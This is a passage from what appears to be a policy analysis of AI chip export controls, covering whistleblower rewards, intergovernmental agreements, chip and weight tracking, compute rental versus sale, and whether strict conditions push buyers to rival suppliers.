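IAPS, which supports the bill, reports that Singapore's arrests over servers worth $390 million followed an anonymous tip. It also points to a similar programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has helped produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. Research suggests that programme has reduced fraud, though IAPS calls its effects understudied. The penalty total may overstate the programme's effect, since regulators might have discovered some of the cases anyway.

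An informant's reward depends on whether the violator can pay the fine. A $30 million diversion could lead to a fine of $60 million and a reward of up to $18 million. But if the violator is a small reseller with $200,000 in the bank, the informant can expect $60,000 at most. IAPS acknowledges that much AI chip smuggling seems to involve such resellers. An informant would receive nothing if their evidence led BIS to put a foreign company on the Entity List without fining it. The bill would therefore probably work best against staff and partners of large server makers and distributors.

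### Agreements between governments

A host government can search a building or require a data centre to open its accounts, which American officials generally can't do abroad on their own. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments agree on common export rules and leave the licensing to national agencies. They could set quotas for buyers and punish violators by suspending their export privileges or denying them firmware updates. Withholding updates would affect chips already delivered, though the chips might run well enough without the updates.

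Such an agreement works best for chips that governments already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that even when the facilities of concern are small, it remains feasible to monitor known chips and track new ones, but not to find hidden chips. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, which is about the power used by 10,000 H100s. At that rate, 758 H100s, enough to exceed the American limit on remote access, would use about 0.76 megawatts.

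Research by Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company, but located the buildings for only 15%. The search for buildings covered only large sites, so a fuller effort would find more. Still, recording a chip when it leaves the factory is much easier than looking for it later. Once someone has copied model weights, there is no comparable starting point for tracking them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes monitoring every copy of a released model as difficult, and suggests keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring that closely.

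The exporting country also has to trust the host government. A government that earns a lot from data centres may prefer not to find violations. An agreement also gives it some control over what foreign inspectors see.

### Renting access or refusing the sale

A supplier that keeps its chips and rents out access to them doesn't need to check whether a buyer has moved them. It can also limit how much computing each customer gets. Renting out 1,000 chips for 30 days provides 720,000 chip-hours, and the supplier can refuse to provide more, whereas a buyer can run its chips for years. Similarly, a developer that offers a model through an API keeps the weights.

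The supplier still has to know its customers, who may resell their access or use the rented chips to train a model and take it away. Honest customers depend on the supplier every day, so a mistaken cut-off hurts them immediately. The November rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a government that relied on renting out access to chips there would need another law to control who rents it.

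Refusal is the simplest condition to administer. Officials wouldn't have to predict what a refused buyer would do, but they would still have to recognise front companies and catch smugglers. Roll Call reports that Brian Mast's chip export bill would combine refusal with licensing and set a separate performance threshold for each.

The case for refusing an export is strongest when the government could recover the least afterwards. If a model's weights would be dangerous in the wrong hands, instalments and deposits do little once the buyer has the file. Withholding the weights but offering API access gives up much less than refusing all use of the model. For ordinary chip sales, refusal seems excessive if the buyer will accept frequent checks.

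### Whether strict conditions drive buyers away

Every condition burdens honest buyers, and some may switch to another supplier. Jensen Huang's argument that a ban helps Nvidia's Chinese competitors could also apply to a condition that is burdensome enough. He has said that Chinese products can now do much of what Nvidia's chips do, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Nvidia has an interest in this argument, but it may still be right.

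Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports in 2026 provide some support. However, the Washington Examiner relays a Reuters report from January that Beijing had allowed three of China's largest technology companies to buy H200s, as it tried to balance their needs against the growth of domestic industry. Beijing's import policy probably affected sales more than the American conditions did. The high prices sellers in mainland China were asking for H200 servers also suggest that many buyers did not consider domestic chips an equal substitute.

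Buyers also have few alternative suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that export controls have been "mostly successful" in limiting the spread of the best chips, despite re-exports through third countries. It adds that the controls would have less leverage if supply became less concentrated. Strict conditions could cause this over several years by giving customers a reason to invest in alternatives, so current sales can't show whether they will.

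Conditions may also make some sales possible. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could verify how buyers used chips, they might not need to restrict whole countries, and American companies could earn more. The Atlantic Council article makes a similar case for the Chip Security Act. Both arguments depend on governments relaxing their controls for buyers that accept checks.

A fall in sales after a government tightens its conditions would be ambiguous evidence, because some of the lost customers would be honest companies that disliked the checks and others would be smugglers. To tell them apart, officials could look at whether these customers had bought a rival's chips for their own data centres or stopped buying chips altogether.

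Customers can switch models more easily than chips, because anyone can download a published model and no factory has to supply it. Developers that impose strict conditions on a closed model will probably lose more customers as published models catch up.
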